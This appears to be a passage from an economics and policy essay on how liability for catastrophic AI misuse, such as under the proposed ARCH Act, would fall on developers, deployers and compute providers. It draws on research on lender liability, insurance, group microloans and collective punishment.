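The proof depends on the provider and each customer agreeing on the fee and the customer's safety spending together. Tsoy merges those two stages of the game because a liable provider wants to make sure its customers take some care. If the developer can't check what the deployer does, the deployer decides after the fee is fixed. The safety measure costs the deployer $5 million but then saves it only $4 million, because the developer pays for a third of the accidents, so the deployer drops the measure. In this case, moving liability to the developer would reduce safety. This could easily happen with user screening, since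 a developer seldom knows who a deployer's users are.

A developer also makes some decisions after the fee is fixed, such as how quickly to investigate a flagged account. Suppose spending $1 million on faster investigations would prevent $6 million in accidents. The developer would save nothing under the old law and $2 million under the new one, so the new law would lead it to spend the money even though its customers had already paid for the expected claims.

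The result also assumes that the firms can pay. In the $60 billion case, the four firms bear $31.05 billion under several liability and the full $60 billion under joint and several liability. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, their expected annual liability rises from $310.5 million to $600 million. Tsoy's result could apply to a reallocation of the first $310.5 million, but the other $289.5 million is new liability for losses that the victims previously bore.

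New liability has two opposing effects in the model. Safety spending rises and falls with

(1 − *a* − *w*) × *b*

where 1 is the most that anyone would pay for the product, *a* is the cost of production and of accidents that training can't prevent, *w* is the cost of running the model, and *b* measures the accident costs that more training would reduce. New liability adds to both *a* and *b*. Suppose that *a* + *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1, which gives 0.05. If the law adds 0.02 to each of *a* and *b*, the result rises to 0.0576 and the firms spend more on safety. If it adds 0.1 to *a* and 0.02 to *b*, the result falls to 0.048. The market shrinks so much that the firms spend less.

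Tsoy considers only errors that decline predictably as safety training increases, and assumes that accident costs are small compared with the market. The model is more useful for showing when liability doesn't matter than for predicting how developers would respond to the risk of terrorist misuse.

A developer that gives its weights away charges no access fee, so it cannot pass liability on by raising one. Tsoy finds that firms using a free model generally end up with less total safety training, because no provider adds any for them.

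### When the price is fixed

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, leave prices out of their model. Their vendor, which corresponds to the developer here, makes a fixed gain from selling its system. It chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. A deployer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, which is more likely when the system is easy to audit and the deployer has been monitoring it.

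The vendor makes the system just auditable enough to win the contract, because anything more would cost money and make penalties more likely. The deployer monitors to recover some of its own losses, and it recovers less when it can't credibly threaten to leave the vendor. A deployer that has built its product around one vendor therefore monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of exposure and spends less on preventing harm. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", meaning that the paperwork is in order but the system is not as safe as it should be.

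The paper's numerical example starts with a 60 percent chance of harm if the vendor does nothing. The first three rows of the table come from the paper. The last row adds liability for the harm itself, whether or not anyone has evidence of what went wrong, set at a fifth of the paper's original penalty.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's safety effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
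| Leaving the vendor is costly | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Leaving is cheaper | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Leaving is cheaper, with strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Leaving is costly, with liability for harm | 0.02 | 0.41 | 19% |

Liability for harm roughly halves the danger in this example, but it also roughly halves the deployer's monitoring, because there is less harm to find. The model supports making the developer strictly liable more than it supports making firms monitor one another. It also predicts that a deployer with more to lose will monitor more, which pushes the vendor to be safer. This is an argument against exempting deployers.

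Burnat and Davidson didn't fit their numbers to real data, and they leave out deliberate misuse. The vendor in their model also can't recover its liability from customers, but a vendor whose customers find it hard to leave can probably raise its prices.

### Indemnity clauses

An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else owes. If a customer indemnifies a developer, a victim can still sue the developer, because the victim never signed the contract, but the developer can then claim the money back from the customer.

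Standard AI contracts contain indemnities in both directions. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims arising from their applications or their violations of OpenAI's policies. The terms also generally limited each side's liability to the other to a year's fees. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long had a similar limit, and requires customers to cover claims arising from how they or their users use the service. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, but those promises don't cover claims over a terrorist attack. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public.

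These contracts partly support the Future of Life Institute's complaint that developers push liability onto smaller firms. But a developer can't recover more from an indemnity than the firm that gave it can pay. A deployer with $1 billion can cover half of a developer's $2 billion liability for an attack, but less than 2 percent of a $60 billion liability.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would void any promise by someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act, whether the promise was signed before or after the harm. It would also override contract terms that limit a victim's remedies or send the claim to arbitration.

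The ban would protect a small deployer from going bankrupt over a model it couldn't inspect, but it could reduce safety when the deployer is large. Suppose a bank with $200 billion refuses to screen the users of its chatbot. An indemnity would give the bank a strong reason to start, whereas the Act exempts the bank from liability and stops the developer from passing its losses on to it. The developer could still require screening in the contract and end the bank's access for refusing, but it would first have to notice that the bank wasn't screening users.

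The ban could also cost victims money. In the $60 billion case, the Act leaves them $20 billion short. A rich company's promise to cover the developer's liability could help fill the gap, but the Act would void that promise unless the company was itself a frontier developer.

Read literally, the clause would also void liability insurance, since an insurer is not a frontier developer and its policy is a promise to indemnify. The drafters can hardly have intended this, because one of the Act's findings concerns harm too large for victims and downstream firms to insure against. A legislature should add an exception for insurance. It should also consider contracts under other states' laws, since the ban makes an indemnity unenforceable only in the courts of the state that passes it.

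The Act doesn't restrict prices, so a developer that can't collect from a deployer after an attack can charge all its deployers more beforehand. Higher fees are better for safety than an indemnity from a solvent customer, because the developer keeps them whether or not an attack happens and still loses money if one does.

### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to take care, because the insurer pays for the firm's mistakes. The insurer can restore that reason by inspecting the firm, charging it more if it is careless, or refusing to cover it. The insurer would then do much of the monitoring that advocates of joint liability want from other firms in the supply chain.

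The available insurance would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.5% of a $60 billion loss. The limit on the payout also limits how much the insurer would spend on inspections. The user screening in the earlier example would save that insurer $1.2 million a year, compared with $160 million for a developer that stood to lose $40 billion.

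Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks altogether. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced a broad AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Cyber insurance has a separate gap. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain government-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

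A few specialists sell insurance for AI and inspect the systems they cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and examines each system before covering it. Armilla began offering policies backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025, and it first tests how well a customer's model works. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. These firms mostly insure everyday failures, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy. An insurer can use tests to estimate how often such failures will happen, but it has no record of past AI-assisted biological attacks on which to base a price.

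Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect insuring the results of AI systems to become a valuable business, because checking those results will become the scarce part of the work. After its first large claim, though, an AI insurance market could shrink as quickly as the pollution insurance market did in the 1980s. In 1980 Congress made polluters liable for cleaning up toxic sites, and by 1983 at least a dozen American insurers offered pollution cover. By the end of 1984 London's reinsurers, who insure other insurers, had pulled out. Only about eight pollution insurers remained in the world, and just two of them would cover heavy risks such as chemical plants.

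### Leaving the risk to a company with little money

A firm can avoid large damages by moving dangerous work to a company that couldn't pay them, such as a subsidiary it sets up or an outside supplier. In a research grant proposal on hazardous industries, Rausser describes both kinds of company as typically short of capital and expecting to go bankrupt if there is an accident.

The classic evidence comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990). Ringleb and Wiggins studied dangers such as toxic substances at work, where an illness may appear decades after exposure and the company may no longer exist by then. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they estimated that the expansion of liability had increased the number of small firms in hazardous industries by about 20 percent.

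Small firms may have multiplied for other reasons, and later research is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002) compares pollution across states with different liability rules and finds that strict liability made toxic releases less frequent and less severe. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. This suggests that they may have specialised in riskier work, though their number had not necessarily grown. Liability can apparently improve safety overall while concentrating the remaining danger in firms that can't pay for the harm they cause.

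Unlike occupational disease, an attack using AI may cause its damage within days, which leaves little time to dissolve a company. But the damages are large enough that firms would still be tempted to avoid liability. Suppose the developer with $40 billion stops fine-tuning its model for biology companies and lets an independent start-up with $50 million do it. If only the firm that did the fine-tuning were liable, the most it could lose would be $50 million.

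Joint liability is fairly good at stopping firms from avoiding liability by moving risky work to another company. Under the ARCH Act, the developer of a base model stays liable even if a start-up does the fine-tuning. A parent company is also liable for its subsidiary if it manages the subsidiary's AI development from day to day. But the Act protects passive investors and lenders, so a rich company could put billions into a separate lab, stay out of its management, and lose only its investment after a catastrophe. Legislators may accept this because few people would invest in a company whose debts could bankrupt them. However, the protection gives the investors best placed to insist on precautions a reason to stay out of the lab's decisions.

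### What happened when banks became liable

Like banks, compute providers supply something a risky company can't operate without, usually have more money than their customers, and see only part of what their customers do. Economists have studied for decades what happens when the law makes a bank pay for a borrower's pollution.

Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be* (1995) showed that greater lender liability can cause more accidents. Suppose the owner of a small chemical company will make $10 million this year if there is no accident, and nothing if an accident bankrupts the company. Precautions costing $900,000 would cut the chance of an accident from 15 to 5 percent. This raises the owner's expected earnings by 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million, so the owner pays for the precautions.

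Now the law makes the bank pay $40 million to the victims of any accident. Even if the owner takes precautions, the bank expects to pay 5 percent of $40 million, or $2 million. It can collect extra interest only in the 95 percent of cases where the company survives, so it charges $2.1 million more. The owner now has only $7.9 million to lose, which makes the precautions worth $790,000, less than they cost. The owner stops taking them, and the chance of an accident triples. (A bank that foresaw this would charge even more, which would only make things worse.)

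Pitchford concluded that it was best to make the lender liable for part of the damage, or to require the owner to put a minimum amount of money into the company. He assumed that the lender can't require precautions in the loan contract, that competition leaves the lender no profit to give up, and that any accident bankrupts the company.

Other economists disputed these assumptions. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, found that full lender liability produces the best outcome when the lender can observe both the firm's profits and its precautions. When the lender can't observe profits, full liability makes it lend too little, and partial liability does better. In a reply to critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power reduce the problem.

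Another solution is for the lender to penalise a company for small accidents. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) traces this idea to work by Lewis, Sappington and Pitchford. The lender can do this if the company's minor spills are visible and reveal how likely it is to have a major one. A developer could do something similar by charging a deployer more when its users keep trying to get dangerous answers. This would work less well against an attacker who behaves normally until the last moment.

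Bellon also tested the theory on real companies, comparing factories in Alabama, Florida and Georgia with factories elsewhere, before and after a 1996 change in the law. In 1990, the federal appeals court covering those three states had ruled that a lender could be liable for a borrower's pollution merely because it could influence the borrower. Congress overruled that test in 1996.

Once lenders faced less liability, on-site pollution rose by 13.7 percent relative to other factories, and the chance of at least one environmental violation rose by 17.54 percent. If Pitchford's effect had dominated, pollution should have fallen. Production didn't change. The increase in pollution was larger at companies close to bankruptcy or deep in debt, where banks had the most reason to worry and the most power. Pollution not covered by the liability law didn't increase, which makes a general economic change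 in the three states a less likely explanation. A 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* finds that investment in pollution control fell by 14.7 percent, and that lenders facing more liability had used loan prices to push borrowers to improve.

This is good evidence that a firm can influence another firm's safety when the law makes it pay for the other's harm. But the average cleanup in 1995 cost $25 million to $30 million, an amount a bank could pay and might expect to face again. Pollution also leaves traces in soil and water that banks could have inspected. A supplier liable for a one-time catastrophe caused through a private conversation with a model would have much less evidence to act on.

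Pitchford's effect is probably small for a large developer. In the $60 billion case with reallocation, the compute provider bears $18.95 billion, so a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe gives it an expected cost of $189.5 million a year. Charging the developer for all of that would reduce the $40 billion the developer has at stake by less than half a percent. But even a $5 million surcharge would take a tenth of the fine-tuner's $50 million. The argument against making compute providers liable is therefore stronger where their customers are small and the providers can't see what those customers do.

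A compute provider also has more power over its customers than a typical bank does, because it can cut them off at once and has few large competitors. Some providers own stakes in their customers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. These stakes may give providers better information about those customers and a share of the profits to protect.

Liable suppliers may turn customers away. *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (Burcat, Chadwell and colleagues, 1991) reported that companies in many industries could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit and accepting numerous conditions. A compute provider could similarly ask for a safety audit. But if it can't tell a good audit from a bad one, it is cheaper to refuse small or unfamiliar customers, which would shut out honest biology start-ups along with dangerous users. Liability can also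 make a supplier too lenient. *Environmental Risks*, a study of bank liability, finds that a liable bank is more willing to refinance a company after an accident, which weakens the company's reason to prevent one. A compute provider might likewise keep a careless developer in business to avoid paying the rest of the developer's damages.

A badly written exemption can also discourage supervision that might prevent harm, as happened with the banks. In 1985, a court held Mellon Bank liable for a borrower's pollution because it had supervised the business closely, while two less involved lenders escaped liability. The ARCH Act's exemption for compute providers has a similar weakness, because it covers only those that don't direct or materially shape a model's design, training, evaluation or release. A provider that insisted on safety tests before each release might lose the exemption. It would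 still not be liable unless it also met the definition of a frontier developer, but its lawyers could well advise it not to get involved.

Congress dealt with this problem in the 1996 law by listing things a lender could do without becoming liable, including inspecting a site, putting environmental conditions in a loan, and requiring the borrower to deal with a leak. A similar list for compute providers might include checking customers' identities, requiring audits, and suspending suspicious accounts.

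### Suppliers beyond the courts' reach

A deployer can also download an open-weight model from a developer in another country. If someone uses the deployer's product in an attack, the victims may be unable to collect from the developer even if it is clearly liable.

American courts can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the place where the victim sues. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey couldn't sue the British maker of the machine there, because the company hadn't targeted the state. A foreign developer that posts weights for the whole world could similarly argue that it hasn't targeted any particular state. The ARCH Act applies whenever someone in the state can access the model, but a state can't override the constitutional limits on its courts. Victims who won would still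 have to find the developer's assets in the United States or persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which would be difficult in China.

If the developer in the $60 billion case can't be sued, the victims recover nothing under the ARCH Act, because the Act doesn't make the other three firms liable. If those firms are jointly and severally liable too, the compute provider can still pay nearly all the damages. The case for including the compute provider is therefore strongest when the developer can't be sued, although the provider may have had no dealings with the developer and no way to influence how it trained the model.

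The ARCH Act could also give foreign models a price advantage. A domestic developer with $40 billion and a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would need about $400 million a year to cover its expected losses. Spreading that over $20 billion of sales would raise prices by 2 percent, too little to make most customers switch. Identity checks, slower approvals and refused requests might drive away more customers, including some the checks were meant to catch.

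The federal AI LEAD Act handles this better, because a deployer can use the way out of a case that Barnes & Thornburg describes only if the developer is available to be sued. A deployer that chooses a supplier beyond the court's reach can still be held liable, so it has a reason to test the model carefully or to prefer a supplier that can share the damages.

The EU has long held importers liable alongside foreign manufacturers, and its new directive keeps that rule. The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software doesn't protect a manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product. A European company that sells a chatbot based on free foreign weights can therefore be liable for defects in those weights.

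Joint liability rules work best on deployers with substantial assets to lose. A bank that could owe billions has good reason to ask who trained its model and how easily someone could remove the safeguards. A start-up with $1 million would lose at most $1 million whichever model it chose, so it may well take a free one without asking.

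## Whether joint debt makes borrowers monitor one another

Some banks make borrowers pay one another's debts, much as the law once made banks pay for their borrowers' pollution. People have often cited these group loans in support of joint liability since the 1980s, because very poor borrowers without collateral repaid them unusually well. The loans also provide better evidence than most of the law does, because researchers have removed joint liability from some groups at random and measured the effect on defaults and monitoring.

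### How a group loan works

The best-known joint-liability lender is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh. *The economics of lending with joint liability* (Ghatak and Guinnane, 1999) describes its original system. Five people from the same village form a group and meet every week. Two of them get loans, which they repay in weekly instalments over a year. If they keep up their payments, two more members get loans, and so on. If anyone defaults, the whole group loses access to future credit, so the others often cover a missed payment.

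Joint liability lending is older than Grameen Bank. In 1908, two brothers, both labourers, each borrowed 100 marks from a German credit cooperative, and each could offer only the other's signature as security.

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) reported that Grameen's loans averaged about $70 and that about 2 percent defaulted, while some other lenders had default rates of 60 to 70 percent. Advocates of group loans attribute the low default rate to the borrowers, who can choose reliable partners, watch how they use the money, and press them to repay.

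In theory, careful borrowers end up with careful partners. Suppose a careful borrower's business succeeds 90 percent of the time and a reckless borrower's 60 percent. A borrower whose own business succeeds must pay $20 if her partner's fails. Having a careful partner instead of a reckless one saves a careful borrower an average of 0.9 × 0.3 × $20, or $5.40. It saves a reckless borrower only $3.60, because she is less often able to pay for her partner. A reckless borrower therefore can't offer a careful one enough to make up for the extra risk, and has to partner with another reckless borrower.

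### Stiglitz's case for peer monitoring

Stiglitz focused on what borrowers do with the money. A borrower whose losses are capped may prefer a risky project, because the bank bears much of the loss if it fails. Her neighbour can see which project she has chosen, even though the bank can't.

Suppose two women each borrow $100 and owe $120 if their businesses succeed. A safe project has a 90 percent chance of earning $158, and a risky one has a 60 percent chance of earning $180. If each woman is liable only for her own loan, her expected profit is $36.00 from the risky project and $34.20 from the safe one, so she chooses the risky one. The bank can then expect to get back $72 of the $120 on average.

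Now the bank makes each of them pay $20 if she succeeds and her partner fails. The table shows what one woman can expect to earn.

| Her project | Partner chooses safe | Partner chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $32.40 | $27.00 |
| Risky | $34.80 | $31.20 |

If the two women decide together, they choose the safe project, because $32.40 each is better than $31.20. But each would earn more by gambling, whatever her partner did. If they decide separately, they both gamble, and joint liability only makes them poorer.

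Ghatak and Guinnane find a similar result in a more general model. Joint liability leaves borrowers' behaviour unchanged if each chooses alone, but improves it if they can agree on what to do and enforce the agreement. In the example, a woman who breaks the agreement gains $2.40. If falling out with her neighbour would cost her the equivalent of $10, a 24 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter her. The neighbour would lose $5.40 if her partner gambled, so she has a reason to spend up to that amount on watching her.

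Stiglitz assumes that the two borrowers cooperate and that watching each other takes no effort because they live next door. He acknowledges that joint liability moves risk from a bank to poor people who are less able to bear it. He proves that the benefit outweighs this drawback when each borrower is liable for only a small part of her partner's loan. The proof doesn't cover large liabilities, such as a compute provider's liability for most of a $60 billion loss.

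### When the whole group's debt falls due

Besley and Coate (1995) pointed out in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* that joint liability can also cause defaults. Suppose two borrowers owe $100 each, and access to future loans is worth $150 to each of them. A borrower liable only for herself will pay $100 to keep that access. If her partner has nothing and the bank demands both debts, she has to pay $200 to keep something worth $150. She defaults, and the bank gets nothing instead of $100. If future loans were worth $250 to her, she would pay both debts and the bank would get $200.

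Pressure from neighbours can help if the partner has the money but doesn't want to pay. It does little if she is simply broke.

A Muslim organisation in India issued a religious ruling telling Muslims to stop repaying their microloans. Giné, Krishnaswamy and Ponce found that borrowers who belonged to several groups were more likely to default on loans from the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts. In 80 percent of the groups, either everyone repaid or nobody did, compared with only 20 percent of neighbourhoods. This suggests that joint debt, and not just neighbourhood sentiment, led whole groups to default.

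This problem should be smaller for large AI firms, because a court can seize their assets even if they don't want to pay, whereas a village bank's main threat was to stop lending.

### Removing joint liability from existing groups

Lenders usually choose joint liability for particular places and customers, so comparing default rates on joint and individual loans is a poor way to measure its effect. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, avoided this problem by running two randomised trials at the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines.

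Its customers were women with small businesses, whose first loans were roughly $18 to $90. They belonged to lending centres that usually started with 15 to 30 members, divided into groups of five. If a woman didn't repay, the other four in her group were liable first, and then the whole centre.

One trial covered all 169 of the bank's centres on the island of Leyte, which had 3,285 active borrowers when it began in August 2004. Giné and Karlan randomly chose 80 centres to convert to individual liability, in three waves ending in May 2005, and the other 89 kept joint liability. Borrowers in both sets of centres still met every week and made their payments in front of one another. The researchers followed them until May 2007, nearly three years after the first conversions.

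The women had already chosen their partners under joint liability and did not expect the conversions. The trial could therefore test whether joint liability improved monitoring and enforcement, separately from any effect on who joined. No group objected to the change, and the researchers often saw borrowers clap when they heard about it.

Conversion had no detectable effect on default. Among the original borrowers, about 0.2 percent of the average loan was unpaid on its due date. The estimated effect on this share was a fall of 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.2 points, which rules out an increase of more than about 0.1 points.

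The estimate of how many borrowers paid late is less precise. About 3 percent still owed something 30 days after the due date. The article's table shows this share rising by 1.1 percentage points after conversion, plus or minus 2.2, but the text calls it a fall of the same size. If the table is right, the result is consistent with the number of late payers doubling, even though the sums they owed stayed tiny.

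The result was similar for 2,985 loans made before a conversion and due afterwards. This is a useful check because borrowers in converted centres later took out smaller loans, which might have been easier to repay.

The average centre had about 15 active accounts, and converted centres gained about 2.8 more than the others. They were also an estimated 13.7 percentage points less likely to close, though this result was only weakly significant. By May 2007, 26 converted centres and 37 of the others had closed. The bank didn't lend more overall, because the loans were smaller. New members of converted centres reported less trouble making their payments, which suggests that some reliable people had stayed away to avoid guaranteeing other people's debts.

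In November 2005, Giné and Karlan asked borrowers how many payments the other members had missed in the past three months, and compared the answers with the bank's records. The original borrowers were off by about 0.7 payments on average. Conversion increased the error by about 0.1 payments for them and about 0.26 for new members. New members of converted centres were also 5.9 percentage points less likely to predict correctly who would miss a payment. But borrowers in converted centres were about as good as the others at saying whether a member had missed any payments, and at naming her business.

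Joint liability seemed to make borrowers watch one another somewhat more closely, but it did not make them noticeably more likely to repay. Giné and Karlan acknowledge another explanation for the difference in what borrowers knew, which is that a woman who has to help cover a missed payment will remember it. In that case, her knowledge comes from covering the missed payment and may have done nothing to prevent it.

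The trial is an imperfect test of joint liability because the bank also moved the groups' shared savings into individual accounts when it converted them. Joint liability may also not have been very strict to begin with. In *Group versus Individual Liability*, an early report on the trial, Giné and Karlan (2006) stated that the bank enforced it, but in a later paper with the same title, Giné and Karlan (2009) wrote that enforcement was up to the bank's loan officers. In practice, the bank was already giving new loans to reliable members while others in their group were in default, so removing a stricter rule might have had a larger effect.

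Default increased after conversion among women with weak ties to the rest of their centre, which the average does not show. Women with strong ties may have kept paying to protect their reputations, or they may have been more trustworthy.

Giné and Karlan suggest that monitoring might matter only in extreme circumstances that didn't arise during the three years of their study. This possibility matters for catastrophic misuse, which is much rarer than a missed payment. But it is hard to see why people who gain so little from monitoring in ordinary years would keep it up for decades in case of a disaster.

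### Starting with individual liability

In its other trial, the bank tested joint liability in places where it had never lent. It identified 124 suitable villages, and the researchers randomly assigned 43 to joint liability, 41 to individual liability, and 40 to joint liability for the first loan only. Villagers knew the terms before they joined, so the results also include any effect of those terms on who chose to borrow. Weekly meetings and public payments were again the same everywhere. The bank opened centres between 2005 and 2007, and Giné and Karlan followed repayment until May 2008.

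Default rates were again about the same. The share of borrowers who still owed money 30 days after the due date averaged 6.8 percent, and it was 1.8 percentage points lower under individual liability than under joint liability, plus or minus about 2.7. Phasing out joint liability after the first loan also made no significant difference.

But the bank opened centres in only 68 of the 124 villages: 27 with joint liability, 23 with individual liability and 18 with the phased version. Loan officers told the researchers they were reluctant to lend in some places without guarantors. If they avoided the riskiest villages when they had no guarantors, individual liability would look safer than it was.

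The officers also spent about 90 more minutes a week collecting payments in each centre with individual liability, so the bank may have replaced some of the borrowers' monitoring with its own. But in the Leyte trial, the officers spent no more time on the converted centres, and default still didn't rise noticeably.

### Evidence from other countries

A trial in rural Mongolia by Attanasio and colleagues (2015) also found no difference in repayment between joint and individual loans. It was a less direct test of joint liability because several other loan terms also differed. According to Giné and Karlan, the individual borrowers had to provide collateral and made their payments at a bank branch instead of a group meeting.

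The Mongolian trial's results on how people used the money were more encouraging. Joint loans led more women to run businesses and improved what their households ate, while individual loans had no clear effect on poverty. Attanasio and colleagues suspected that women with joint loans were less likely to divert the money to other uses, such as gifts to relatives. If so, peer monitoring can change behaviour in ways that don't show up in default rates.

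The best evidence that peers can monitor successfully comes from Peru. In *Social Connections and Group Banking* (2007), Karlan studied a lender that assigned people to groups almost at random. Members who lived closer to the rest of their group, or were culturally more similar to them, repaid and saved more. Members also seemed to know whom to blame for a default, since they punished some defaulters and forgave others. But all the groups had joint liability, so the study can't show whether members would have behaved differently without it.

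Close ties among borrowers don't always improve repayment. Ahlin and Townsend (2007), in *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, found that groups whose members shared more with one another repaid less well. Groups repaid better where defaulters were likely to lose access to loans throughout the village. These findings are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than results from nearly random assignment. Still, friends would plausibly find it hard to punish one another, and a cloud company that owns part of an AI developer might be similarly reluctant to cut it off.

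*How Important are Peer Effects in Group Lending* (2008) estimates that a borrower in an Indian programme would be 15 percent more likely to repay in full if everyone else in the group did. Members may have pressed one another to pay. The effect could also be the reverse of the problem Besley and Coate describe, since a borrower whose partners have all paid has only her own debt to cover.

De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016) offer a theory that may explain some of these mixed results. They find that individual liability works better when social ties are weak, because borrowers can't put much pressure on one another, and that joint liability works better when ties are moderately strong. When ties are very strong, individual liability can be better again, because neighbours will help one another repay without a contract requiring it.

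### Liability, meetings and future loans

Joint liability was only one part of the Grameen system. *Exploiting Social Networks to Alleviate Credit Market Failures* (2002) notes that the bank also monitored borrowers itself, collected payments on a regular schedule, and promised new loans to people who repaid. Any of these could have produced the bank's low default rate.

Public meetings can encourage repayment even if nobody is liable for anyone else, because a woman who misses a payment does so in front of her neighbours. Feigenberg and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned new borrowers in India, who were liable only for their own loans, to meet weekly or monthly. Those who met weekly spent more time together outside the meetings and were more willing to share risks. They were also about a third as likely to default on their next loan, during which both groups met equally often.

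The prospect of another loan is a separate incentive. Breza studied a lender in southern India after a mass default, while joint liability was suspended. According to Giné and Karlan, Breza found that borrowers were more likely to repay if other members of their group were close to qualifying for a new loan. Those members had a lot to lose, and may have pressed the others to pay even though group members were no longer liable for one another's debts.

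The table shows which of the three incentives differed between the borrowers in each study.

| Study | Joint liability | Public meetings | Prospect of new loans | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, existing centres | Removed from some | Same | Same | None detected |
| Philippines, new villages | Varied | Same | Same | None detected |
| Mongolia | Varied | Varied | Same | None detected |
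| India, weekly or monthly meetings | None | Varied | Same | Better with weekly meetings |
| India, after the mass default | Suspended | Not tested | Varied | Better when peers were close to a new loan |

The two Philippine trials are the cleanest tests of joint liability. They suggest that it adds little to repayment when borrowers already meet in public and want another loan, but they don't show what it would do without those incentives. Joint liability might matter more among firms that never have to reveal their failures to one another.

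This evidence also suggests a cheaper way to encourage monitoring. AI firms could regularly tell their partners about attempted misuse, failed safeguards and accounts they had closed, whether or not they were liable for one another. These reports would have to reveal problems well before a catastrophe, as a missed weekly payment does before a borrower defaults on the whole loan.

### When peer pressure worked

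Successful groups were usually small. Stiglitz argued that members of a large group would leave the monitoring to others, because it takes effort and makes enemies. Grameen settled on five members through trial and error. Ghatak and Guinnane cite a programme in Ghana with groups of up to 100, the largest of which had serious trouble supervising and collecting loans. A Kenyan lender made borrowers liable for people in other groups, whom they had not chosen, and some borrowers objected.

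Members also needed to have similar amounts at stake. A woman with a small loan doesn't want to guarantee a neighbour's much larger one, and a richer borrower can expect to pay for poorer ones more often than they pay for her. *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending* (Armendariz and Morduch, 2000) reports that Grameen and BancoSol, a large Bolivian lender, both stopped making group loans to their wealthier and most established customers.

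Borrowers could monitor one another only if they could easily learn what the others were doing. In Bangladesh, borrowers often gave the bank a false reason for wanting a loan, but the other members of their group knew how they were using the money. When a lender in Chicago copied the Grameen model, groups took six to eight months to form because people didn't know whom they could trust. Forming a group didn't guarantee much contact either. In one survey of BancoSol's customers, a third of the groups met only by chance.

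Finally, members had to deal with one another repeatedly and be able to exclude someone who let them down. German cooperatives refused some applicants and occasionally expelled a member who didn't repay. *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000), a model based on fieldwork in Guatemala, also finds that the threat of expulsion discourages borrowers from misusing their loans.

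Only some of these conditions hold in the AI supply chain. The group is small enough when a developer, a fine-tuner, a deployer and a compute provider work on one model, but a popular developer may have thousands of deployers. Their stakes differ widely. In the $60 billion case, the deployer can lose $1 billion and the compute provider $100 billion. A developer can easily get information about a fine-tuner's or deployer's model that runs on the developer's own system, but a compute provider that sees only a customer's bill cannot. Firms with continuing contracts deal with one another repeatedly, and a developer or compute provider can exclude a customer by cutting off its access. A small deployer has no such power over its developer, and nobody can take back weights that a fine-tuner has already downloaded. The closest match to a village lending group is therefore a closed-model developer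 and a few large deployers that have billions to lose and regularly share their safety records, while an open-weight developer and the strangers who download its model are the poorest match.

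## What collective punishment achieves and what it provokes

Borrowers who take out a group loan know the terms before anyone defaults, but authorities have punished villages, families, army units and merchant towns for one member's offence without their consent. The usual justification, as with group loans, is that members will monitor one another.

### Why an authority might punish the innocent

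In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), an influential defense of this reasoning, the American law professor Daryl Levinson argues that an authority can sensibly punish a whole group without believing that everyone in it is guilty. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski and Han, 2021) quotes his central claim that group members might face punishment "simply because they are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the people responsible. For example, dockworkers may know which colleague is stealing cargo when the police don't, and they can easily make the thief's life miserable. If the port cuts everyone's pay after each theft, they have a reason to do so.

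On this view, some ordinary liability rules are also collective sanctions. An employer pays for harm its employees cause at work partly because it can supervise and dismiss them. According to Miceli's *Collective Responsibility* (2013), Levinson treats this liability as a collective sanction on a group of two bound by a contract. A developer and a deployer that buys access to its model are in a similar position.

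A collective sanction can also deter the culprit directly. Someone willing to risk prison may still hold back to spare a brother or a friend. This is unlikely to work on a terrorist who misuses an AI model, because the attacker has no personal ties to the companies that would pay. An attacker who hated the AI industry might welcome the damage to it. Punishing AI companies can therefore deter misuse only if it makes them more careful or watchful.

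### One culprit among ten companies

*Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (Miceli and Segerson, 2004) compares two ways of dealing with one offender hidden among *n* people. The authority can pay for an investigation and punish its best suspect, who may be innocent. Or it can save the money and punish all *n*, which guarantees that the offender is punished but also punishes *n* − 1 innocent people.

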